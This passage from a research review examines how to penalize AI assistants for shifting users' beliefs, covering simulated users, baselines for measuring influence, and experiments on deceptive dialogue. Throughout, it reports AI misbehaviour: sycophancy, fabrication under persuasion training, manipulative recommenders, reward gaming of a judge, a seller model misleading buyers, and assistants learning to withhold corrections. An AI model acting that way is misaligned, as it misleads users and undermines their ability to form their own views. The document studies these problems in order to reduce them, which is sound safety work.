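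The formula is symmetrical, so choosing the lowest-scored reply should reduce persuasion by a similar amount. This would be the simplest way to control shifts, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not try it. Training a model against the predictor would be riskier than choosing among 12 replies, because choosing keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, with a KL divergence from the original model of at most log 12 − 11/12 ≈ 1.6 per turn. Prolonged training could move the assistant further, towards replies whose effect the predictor underestimates.

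It is also unclear what the predictor learned to recognize. The replies it chose for the Llama models contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The share of claims that were accurate also fell by 2.2 percentage points in the chosen replies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a much sharper rise in fabrication when researchers trained a model to shift a simulated listener's beliefs.

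A penalty based on such a predictor could therefore train an assistant to say less. At the weight of 0.02 per point used in the congestion-charge example, ten additional claims would lower the reward by about 0.06, unless the baseline already allowed for what a well-informed person would think. Most of the information left out would probably be true, since 81% of the claims in these conversations were rated accurate in fact-checking, even though the conversations were meant to persuade.

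## Can simulated users stand in for people during training?

To apply a shift penalty during training, developers need conversations between users and the new version of the assistant, which don't exist yet. They could pay people to have these conversations, but training uses a great many. Williams and colleagues generated about 128,000 opening situations for their experiment. At the British rate of about £2,800 per thousand conversations, one conversation per situation would cost roughly £360,000. Some of the conversations would also harm the people taking part. For example, a half-trained assistant that had learned to encourage drinking would do so with real drinkers before the developer noticed.

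Simulated users avoid both problems. For a shift penalty, a simulated user has to write messages like those people write, since these affect what the assistant says next. It also has to start with views that people hold and change them when a person would, by about as much. Most research on simulated users concerns their messages, but the penalty depends mainly on how their views change.

### Starting views and changes of view

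*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), compares real people with simulated copies of them. The 391 participants, a representative sample of British adults, considered universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic they rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

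The researchers then asked six language models to play each participant. The models received the same statement and comments, the participant's first rating and familiarity with the topic, and a persona based on demographic details and a short personality test. The table compares the models' second ratings with the participants' actual second ratings.

| Model | Average human rating minus simulated rating | Average size of error |
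|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama showed a significant bias in one direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a model with little bias can still be inaccurate. GPT-5 Mini had almost no average bias, yet its typical error was most of the distance between two neighbouring answers. When the researchers split the data by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled out in the total. These differences matter to a developer who wants to penalize bad health advice, because an opposite error about football doesn't correct an error about health. The models may also have seen these public comments, and people's reactions to them, in training, which would make them look better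 than they are.

All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller steps. They also gave too many neutral answers and, with a few exceptions, too few extreme ones. Some of the difference may be because participants repeated their first answer from memory even though their view had moved slightly. But memory can't explain why people who did change their rating moved further than the models predicted.

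The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, but each model gave much the same ranking whichever person it simulated. This is a problem for a penalty, which has to identify the reply that shifts a particular user more. However, the comment someone calls convincing may not be the one that changed their mind.

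These results all depended on giving the models each person's real first rating. When the models predicted it from the persona instead, all six produced an unrealistic spread of opinion, with too few strong views. Their final ratings were also significantly biased when they updated from these predictions. A developer therefore can't create a realistic population from census data alone. Surveying people's starting views is much cheaper than paying for conversations, but the developer would have to survey them on every belief the penalty tracks.

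Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the personas for three of the models, and accuracy sometimes fell and sometimes rose. These traits had little to do with how the real participants changed their minds, but Claude Opus 4.6's predictions still varied with how agreeable the person was, and GPT-5.2's with ethnicity and qualifications. An assistant trained with such users could learn to treat groups differently because of differences that exist only in the simulator.

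The wording of the question also affected some models' answers more than people's. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points on average when the statement favoured it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively. A developer could reduce this error by asking about each belief in both directions and averaging the answers.

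### Drift over many rounds

In a longer simulation, a simulated user's view after one round becomes the starting view for the next. The models update well only when their starting views are realistic, so an error in one round can make the next round worse. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift*. They infer it from their results and did not run a simulation over many rounds.

A small bias in the simulator could add up quickly. Suppose it moves users' opinions 10% closer to neutral in each round, whatever the assistant says. On a 100-point scale where 50 is neutral, a user who starts at 90 will be at 50 + 40 × 0.9⁵ = 73.6 after five rounds and at about 64 after ten. The penalty would then be based on how the assistant affects a mild supporter, even though the real user would still be a committed one.

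*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from longer conversations, though these were between people, with no assistant. The study collected discussions from 697 groups of four Americans, who privately rated a controversial statement before and after chatting with each of the other members. Language models then played the same people, continuing from the models' own earlier messages. The simulated groups converged on a shared opinion much more strongly than the real ones. Fine-tuning three small models on the human discussions reduced this, but their opinions still changed differently from people's. If simulated users converge towards an assistant in the same way, they will exaggerate its influence in long conversations.

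Real people also change their minds unevenly. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. They sorted 84 of these records into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster moved about 4 points on average. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. The clusters mainly separate people who moved a lot from people who didn't, so they may not be distinct types. Even so, simulated users who all moved steadily by 23 points would match the overall average but behave like hardly any of the real participants.

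Suh and colleagues suggest limiting drift by starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns beyond them. They also suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

### What these errors do to a penalty

Suppose a harmless reply shifts the views of only 5 out of 100 people, by 10 points each, and a harmful reply shifts the views of only 10, by 50 points each. A simulator that produces too many small changes and too few large ones might show 50 users shifting by 4 points each after the harmless reply and 60 shifting by 5 points each after the harmful one. The table shows what a penalty would measure in this example if nobody's view would have changed without the assistant.

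| Measure | Harmless reply: people | Harmless reply: simulated | Harmful reply: people | Harmful reply: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average squared shift | 5 | 8 | 250 | 15 |
| Share moving more than 20 points | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

At a weight of 0.02 per point, the penalty should be 0.01 for the harmless reply and 0.10 for the harmful one, but the simulated penalties are 0.04 and 0.06. If the harmful reply's reward is 0.05 higher before the penalty, the harmless reply would score 0.04 higher after an accurate penalty, but the harmful reply scores 0.03 higher after the simulated one.

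The developer could correct this by raising the weight above 0.05, but the penalty on the harmless reply would then be at least 0.10. Vague answers that shift no simulated user would have a large advantage over useful ones. Other forms of penalty do worse. If the shifts are squared, the penalty on the harmful reply is 50 times the penalty on the harmless one with real people, but less than twice as large in the simulation. A penalty on changes of more than 20 points would miss the harm entirely.

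If the small changes go in random directions, averaging would remove most of the false penalty, as it does with noise in ratings, but it would not restore the missing large changes.

The pull towards neutral can even make the penalty larger for a balanced reply than for a flattering one. Suppose a user's enthusiasm for a fringe diet would stay at 90 without the assistant. A balanced reply leaves it at 90, while a flattering one raises it to 94. A simulator that lowers both results by 10 points predicts 80 and 84. Measured from a baseline of 90, these are shifts of 10 and 6 points, so the flattering reply is penalized less. If the same simulator also produces the baseline, the baseline falls to 80 too, and the shifts become the correct 0 and 4. This works only if the pull is equally strong with and without the assistant.

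### Whether simulated users resist as people do

When a user expresses doubt, the assistant may change its next reply, so simulated users should disagree when real users would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether they do, using 1,777 conversations from an expanded version of WildChat in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Huang compared each user's real next message with messages that simulated users wrote after being given the same conversation up to that point.

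Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% when it endorsed their view. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether another language model judged the assistant's position correct.

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushing back | Simulated users pushing back |
|---|---|---|
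| Challenge, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user, which was supposed to hold the same belief, explained what was wrong with it.

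This error matters most for sycophancy. An assistant that endorses a false belief may stop someone from reconsidering it. If the simulated user corrects the mistake anyway, the endorsement will seem to have little effect, and the penalty will be too small.

The gap between simulated and real users is less certain than the table suggests. Language models labelled all the messages, and when Huang tried two other models as judges, the labels from one showed almost no difference between people and the simulator in sensitivity to being challenged. Luna also sometimes replied that the assistant had misread the request, and in a small sample, about half of these replies were disagreement put another way. Counting such replies as pushback would shrink the gap in sensitivity from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

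Other simulators did better on this test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to being challenged about as much as people did, though they pushed back far more often overall. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies did not make it more sensitive. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced its pushback against endorsed errors from 57% to 41%, still well above the rate for people. A person who pushes back may still change their mind later, so even a perfect match on this test would not show that a simulator's beliefs change realistically.

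Some simulated users also shift in response to messages that contain no argument. Moore and colleagues had a program repeat that a statement was true or false. On average, two kinds of prompted language model moved 8 to 10 points further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one dialogue about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated listener by 89 points and GPT-5 moved it by less than 1. A penalty based on such listeners would be large for repetition and almost zero for a real argument.

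Smaller differences in what persuades models and people could also distort training. In the study of ChangeMyView replies, Chen and colleagues found that confidently worded replies were slightly more persuasive to people, but confident wording had no clear effect on the models. Replies that used words such as "we" and "our" were less persuasive, but only to the models. An assistant penalized for persuading the models could therefore learn to say "we" more often without becoming less overconfident.

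### Differences between groups of people

A simulator may be fairly accurate on average but wrong about particular groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with an assistant based on GPT-4o. They compared the assistant's success rate with these people to its success rate when GPT-4o also played the customer. For each group, they calculated the average gap between the two rates across six levels of difficulty.

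The gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also completed fewer tasks for the second group (39.4%, compared with 50.6% for the first). Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

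Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted tasks by success in five simulated runs, and a task that failed all five would probably succeed occasionally in further runs, even with the same simulator. But the selection was the same for every group, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between dialects.

The study measured completed tasks, and simulations of users' beliefs may not be wrong about the same groups. If they are, the average could hide the error. Suppose a reply moves 90% of users by 2 points and the rest by 20, while the simulator predicts 2 points for everyone. The average prediction is only 1.8 points too low, but the prediction for the remaining 10% is 18 points too low. Training could teach an assistant to exploit such an error, as happened when Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat 2% of users differently, because an assistant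 can often recognize a dialect from a few messages.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. With the same assistant on a larger set of tasks, the rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Simulated users are better at comparing assistants than at predicting individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants and ranked them, and GPT-4o played each person in the same experiment. The assistants' overall scores from the real and simulated rankings correlated at 0.98, though a high correlation is easy to reach with only four assistants. Simulated users chose the same favourite as their human counterparts 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A shift penalty could work with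 accurate averages alone, but this experiment measured which assistant people liked, and the average effect on their beliefs may be harder to simulate.

### Simulators trained on real dialogue

Researchers can simulate users by training a model on what users write, rather than prompting an assistant model to play a user. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on the users' messages in WildChat. They then trained one small assistant with this simulator and another with the same Qwen model prompted to play a user. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51%, no better than chance. Using a larger simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned.

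This is good evidence that realistic messages improve an assistant's training. However, the participants judged help with writing tasks, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a user simulator developed at Meta and trained in three stages. The simulator first learns to predict users' next messages in real conversations. It then trains on data in which people reported why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for imitating users realistically, including 13 of their awkward habits, such as changing their requirements or failing to answer a question. On a test that compares simulated conversations with human ones on features such as pacing and how users reveal information, it scored 94.0, while the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6.

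Ordinary assistants make poor simulated customers. In the same study, an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real users but more than 82% when leading commercial models played the user. Assistants trained with MIMESIS then did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5 across nine other user models. All nine were simulators, so the result doesn't establish that the assistants would also do better with people.

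*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator directly to write replies that pass as human. A language model judge is given a user's earlier messages, a real reply and a simulated one, and scores from 1 to 7 which reply looks more like the user's own. The simulator's reward rises as the score favors the simulated reply, but stops rising at 5. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated more human than the real ones. In the same kind of test, 360 people mistook the simulated message for the real one in 57% of choices about chats and 50% of those about Reddit discussions.

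None of these three projects tested whether a simulator that sounds more human also changes its beliefs in a more human way. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because the same message can fit many different beliefs, and a simulator can learn to write it at the right moment without tracking what the user thinks. The reported thoughts used to train MIMESIS contain more information than messages do, but they are not ratings of a belief before and after a conversation.

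Moore and colleagues come closest to answering the question with a simulator that explicitly records its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For the claim that social media make people stupid, for example, the network might include the belief that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each assistant message into arguments, and each argument raises or lowers the relevant probabilities. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. A shift penalty could use the network's probability for a belief directly, but someone would have to build a network for every topic.

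A language model rated how human the conversations and belief changes seemed, giving the Bayesian simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary prompted model 65. The researchers also compared the simulators' beliefs with those of people who had started from similar views. The Bayesian simulator had an average error of 14.3 points and the prompted model 14.5, while one person's answers differed from another's by 15.1. The Bayesian simulator therefore seemed much more human than the prompted model but predicted beliefs only slightly better. The belief comparison covered one topic and 76 people, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

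A larger version of the same test could check a simulator before anyone used it in a penalty. People and simulated users with the same starting views would receive replies from several assistants, including some from late in training, and researchers would compare how many in each group changed their minds and by how much. But researchers could show people only replies that seemed safe enough, so the simulator would remain untested on the most harmful ones.

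## What should the change in a user's views be compared with?

Teachers, doctors and encyclopedias also change people's minds, so a developer who measures a user's shift from the wrong baseline will penalize an assistant for correcting the user's mistakes.

Suppose a user rates her belief in a false claim, that antibiotics cure colds, at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. After she asks an assistant about it, her belief drops to 30. Without the assistant, it would have dropped to 78. A neutral leaflet would have brought it to 60, and a structured discussion with other people and experts would have brought it to 45. The table compares the penalties, in points, on this correction and on a flattering reply that would have raised her belief to 85.

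| Baseline | Her belief at the baseline | Correction (ends at 30) | Flattery (ends at 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial view | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Her view without the assistant | 78 | 48 | 7 |
| Her view after a neutral source | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| Her view after structured deliberation | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| The known facts | 0 | gain of 50 | loss of 5 |

The last row compares how far the user's views are from the truth before and after the chat, so it gives a gain or a loss instead of a penalty.

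Under the first three baselines, the correction is penalized more than the flattery. A penalty on distance is the same in both directions, so the correction is penalized less only if the baseline is below 57.5, the midpoint between 30 and 85. At the earlier weight of 0.02 per point, a baseline of 80 gives a penalty of 1.00 for the correction and 0.10 for the flattery. The two replies about the congestion charge differed in reward by only 0.10 before the penalty. A penalty as large as 1.00 would usually outweigh the rest of the reward, and the assistant would learn to leave mistakes uncorrected.

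### Holding people to their initial views

Comparing with the user's initial view requires the least data, because a developer only has to ask people for their opinion before the chat. But it can give an assistant a reason to interfere when something else changes the user's mind. Suppose her belief starts at 80 and a friend would have brought it down to 60. An assistant that stayed out of the matter would be penalized 20 points, which it could avoid by talking her back up to 80. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding models for keeping views the same might lead them to prevent people from changing their minds, even when people want to.

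Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what could happen if assistants held people to their past values for a long time. In their model, circumstances keep changing, and so do the values that suit them best. Each person learns from circumstances and from neighbours, while an assistant pulls her back towards its record of her past values. For a single person and steady change, her values trail behind the best ones by a distance of

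lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / m)

where v is how fast the best values move, w is how strongly she learns from circumstances, a is how strongly the assistant pulls, and m is how fast its record catches up with her. In the paper's default settings, a and m are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If a is five times m, the lag is six times as large as it would be without the assistant.

In simulations of 1,000 people, recovery from a sudden change took longer the more strongly the assistants anchored their users. After an extreme change, strongly anchored people stayed poorly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. The effect can also spread to institutions that follow public values. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people learn, the paper's formula implies that society changes at half its potential speed without assistants and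 at a third of that potential speed with the default ones.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so it provides no evidence about whether real ones do. It also assumes that some set of values suits each situation best. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever someone has fallen behind, but their formula requires knowing which values are best. A developer who knew those values could use them as the baseline instead.

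Another way to avoid freezing people's opinions is to measure the initial view again before every conversation. But if the penalty squares the shift, it will be much smaller for slow influence than for the same total shift in one conversation. Ten conversations that each move someone by 2 points in the same direction would add up to a penalty of 10 × 4 = 40, while one conversation that moves them by 20 points would have a penalty of 400.

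### What would have happened otherwise

The view the user would have held without the assistant fits the definition of induced shift best. Nobody can observe that view, so researchers have to compare randomly assigned groups or predict it with a user model. They also have to decide what "without the assistant" means, because the user might instead have searched the web, phoned her sister, asked another company's assistant or forgotten the question.

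Researchers who study social media have the same problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues list several baselines used in that field, including a chronological feed, another recommender, no platform at all, and the random recommender from the earlier simulation. The random recommender has no useful counterpart in chat, because an assistant that picked words at random would write gibberish.

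This baseline also includes every other influence on the user, good or bad. If her friends would have talked her into a conspiracy theory, an assistant that talked her out of it would be penalized for the difference.

Comparing with a neutral source gives the developer more control. Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments compared AI chats with information cards, but those cards were one-sided, and a penalty would need balanced material. Someone would have to write that material for every question and measure its effect on views, and people would probably disagree about what counts as balanced.

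The cards also show how a poor source could distort a penalty. In the health experiment, the cards strengthened beliefs more often than the model with no instruction to manipulate did. A penalty on distance from the cards' effect would therefore lower that model's reward for being less persuasive than one-sided advertising.

### Facts, and values that rest on them

If the baseline is the known facts, an assistant gets credit for correcting the belief about antibiotics. Researchers have used one such measure, *belief misalignment*, in training. The developer needs a verified answer to each question, but can do without a control group if a rough estimate is enough. In the example, the belief would have fallen by 2 points without the assistant, so the assistant caused 48 of the 50 points of improvement.

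The evidence leaves many questions uncertain. Suppose a claim is 40% likely given the evidence, and a chat moves a user's belief in it from 80% to 10%. Her distance from the evidence falls from 40 points to 30, which counts as a 10-point gain even though she is now too confident that the claim is false. The measure also ignores how the assistant changed her mind. Frightening her about antibiotics would score as well as explaining what viruses are, if both left her with the same belief.

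Preferences can't be checked against facts. If a user planning a holiday switches from wanting a beach to wanting mountains, a penalty based on her initial view would count the whole change. A penalty based on the view she would have held without the assistant would leave out any change that a friend's photographs would have caused anyway. A guidebook could serve as the neutral source for comparison. A developer couldn't determine from any of these comparisons whether the change was welcome.

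*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, applies different standards to values and facts. An assistant loses 5 points for pressing a user to abandon a stated value and 3 for subtler steering, such as offering unrequested counterarguments. It loses 7 points for failing to point out that a user's claim is false and 10 for repeating the claim as fact. The test scores the text of replies and doesn't measure shifts in users' views, but a penalty for shifts could use the same division, comparing a user's later values with their initial ones and their later factual beliefs with the facts.

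The division between beliefs and values is hard to maintain when a value rests on a factual belief. Someone may oppose nuclear power because she thinks a reactor can explode like an atomic bomb. If an assistant corrects her, she may also become less opposed to nuclear power. A penalty that treats beliefs and values separately would reward the correction but punish the drop in her opposition.

### Which version of a person should judge?

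Carroll and colleagues formalize why preferences are difficult. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning. A system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s. The person can therefore judge an action good before her cognitive state changes and judge the same action bad afterward.

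One definition of influence formalizes the no-assistant baseline as an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it makes the probabilities of her future cognitive states different from what they would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, even if only as a side effect.

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob rates these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

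| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Neither version of Bob would want the other's policy, so a developer has to decide which version's scores to use. The next table gives the totals over three steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | How it judges the system | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
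|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shift reward | Bob as he would have been under inaction | 30 | −300 |
| No-influence constraint | Real-time reward, but only for policies that don't influence him | 30 | ruled out |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | allowed | ruled out |

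Under real-time reward, which resembles a recommender's goal of maximizing engagement over many steps, the system accepts a loss of 100 at the first step and then gains 100 at each later one. Final reward favours conspiracies even with only one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to ordinary fine-tuning on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after it has affected them.

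Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one cognitive state, and at 25 and 20 in the other. The person prefers inaction in both states, but the system keeps the person in the second state for as long as it can because both scores are higher there.

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it gives 300 for showing him conspiracies and −300 for doing nothing, so the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again later may not help, since he will still say he wants the content. Natural-shift reward avoids lock-in when people would change by themselves, but it can't favour improvements they would not have made alone. It can also lead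 to unwanted influence, as with the would-be poet who dislikes the poet's life.

The no-influence constraint and unambiguous desirability both keep the system from acting in Bob's case. That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad of once she has energy. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if it stops a system from drawing Bob into conspiracy theories, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

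A developer could say that the energetic Diana and the natural Bob should be trusted, but that is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the model. Carroll and colleagues' two remaining objectives don't avoid this judgment. One uses a single reward function that the developer considers correct. The other looks only one step ahead, which leaves the natural Bob's views unchanged but keeps showing conspiracy content to a Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist.

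Unambiguous desirability can still allow the system to act. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided self and both possible future selves consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The condition resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. A language tutor would probably pass, but an assistant discussing politics would often fail, because any change of mind that the earlier self would have resented rules the policy out.

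A shift penalty involves the same trade-off. If a developer keeps raising the weight on distance from the no-assistant view, the objective approaches the no-influence constraint and the assistant becomes nearly useless. Lowering the weight allows more unwanted influence. Even an assistant that doesn't answer may shift a user's views, since someone who asks about vaccines and gets no answer may conclude that there is something to hide.

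The examples are tiny, and they assume the system knows every cognitive state and how it changes. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because the choice between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, agrees that the right behaviour is undetermined until someone decides which changing preferences should count. It adds that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

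### Deliberation as a standard

People who disagree about which opinions others should hold may still agree on a fair way to change them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares the influence of assistants with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their opinions before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts.

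The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total and covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of AI chatbots. For the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic and were told to treat the model as a discussion partner. The rest, the control group, chatted about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone.

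In the group that discussed the proposals, ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. Much of this movement may be noise. If answers were as reliable as those of the control group in the feminism study, people whose views stayed the same would still show an average change of about 0.7 points.

Averages over many people are more informative. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats. This correlation was significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who had chatted about travel, which suggests that the correlation depended on discussing the topic. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so a similar correlation would have been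 harder to detect.

Correlation is also too weak a standard for a penalty. If deliberation moves opinion on three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points and an assistant moves it by 2, 4 and 6, the two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, although the assistant's are twice as large. A penalty would have to measure how far apart the two sets of shifts are.

The polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but the chats did not. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points in the polls, while in the chats it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise during the chats was statistically significant, but its difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy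 may be the reason, since a model that agrees with everyone moderates people's views less than a group containing opponents does, but they did not test this.

Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents start at 8 and 2, then move to 7 and 3 after deliberation but to 9 and 1 after talking to an assistant. The average is 5 in every case, so a penalty that compared only average opinions would not capture this difference.

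Comparing the spread as well as the average would still miss how individuals move. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that deliberation can reshuffle who agrees with whom. They measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of people's opinions before and after. If three people at 2, 5 and 8 move to 8, 5 and 2, the average and the spread stay the same while the order reverses. Poll data can show how people who start at 8 move on average, but a particular user might have moved quite differently.

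The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was. This again suggests that users' impressions of a model are a poor guide to how much it influences them. However, the discussion group had only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between models.

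Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not train models to match the polls. An assistant could move people in the same direction as deliberation by very different means, such as faulty or one-sided arguments. It could also do better than deliberation. In the antibiotics example, the assistant incurs a 15-point penalty under the deliberation baseline for lowering a false belief to 30 instead of 45. Another random sample of citizens might have reached other conclusions, and the experts who prepare the briefing materials can't avoid every bias. The approach also rests on Western liberal ideas about how people should form opinions. For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues do not consider a perfect correlation ideal, but a zero or negative one would concern them.

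They propose using the benchmark to check new models before release. Simulated users would take the test first, and people would take it only if the simulation gave an unusual result. This would save money, but a harmful model could pass if the simulators miss large changes of opinion. The benchmark also needs regular new deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and nobody holds such polls on most of the things people ask assistants about, such as whether to forgive a brother or where to go on holiday.

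## What happened when a simulated listener's beliefs entered the reward?

A few experiments have put a simulated listener's beliefs into the reward. The one closest to a shift penalty uses known facts as its baseline, which avoids most disputes about what the listener should believe. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a seller and another a buyer deciding whether to view a house. The seller knew five facts: whether the house was big, whether it had a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood was quiet. The house never fully matched the buyer's preferences, so the seller could gain by misleading the buyer.

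After each of the seller's messages, a language model read the conversation and labeled the buyer's current belief about each fact as 1 or 0. The researchers turned these labels into a score and trained the seller to lower it.

### Two scores for a change of belief

Let φ be the list of facts, b_t the buyer's beliefs after the seller's message t, and n the number of messages. The distance ‖φ − b_t‖ is the number of facts the buyer has wrong. *Deceptive regret* adds up how much the beliefs change from one message to the next, whatever the direction:

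regret = (1/n) Σ_t ‖b_t − b_{t−1}‖

*Belief misalignment* measures how much further from the facts the buyer is at the end than at the start:

misalignment = (1/n) ( ‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖ )

The two scores differ for an honest seller. In one of the paper's examples, the seller truthfully describes a big house in a quiet area, with a backyard but no garage or basement. The buyer initially believes that the house has everything.

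| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Facts wrong | Beliefs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| First reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

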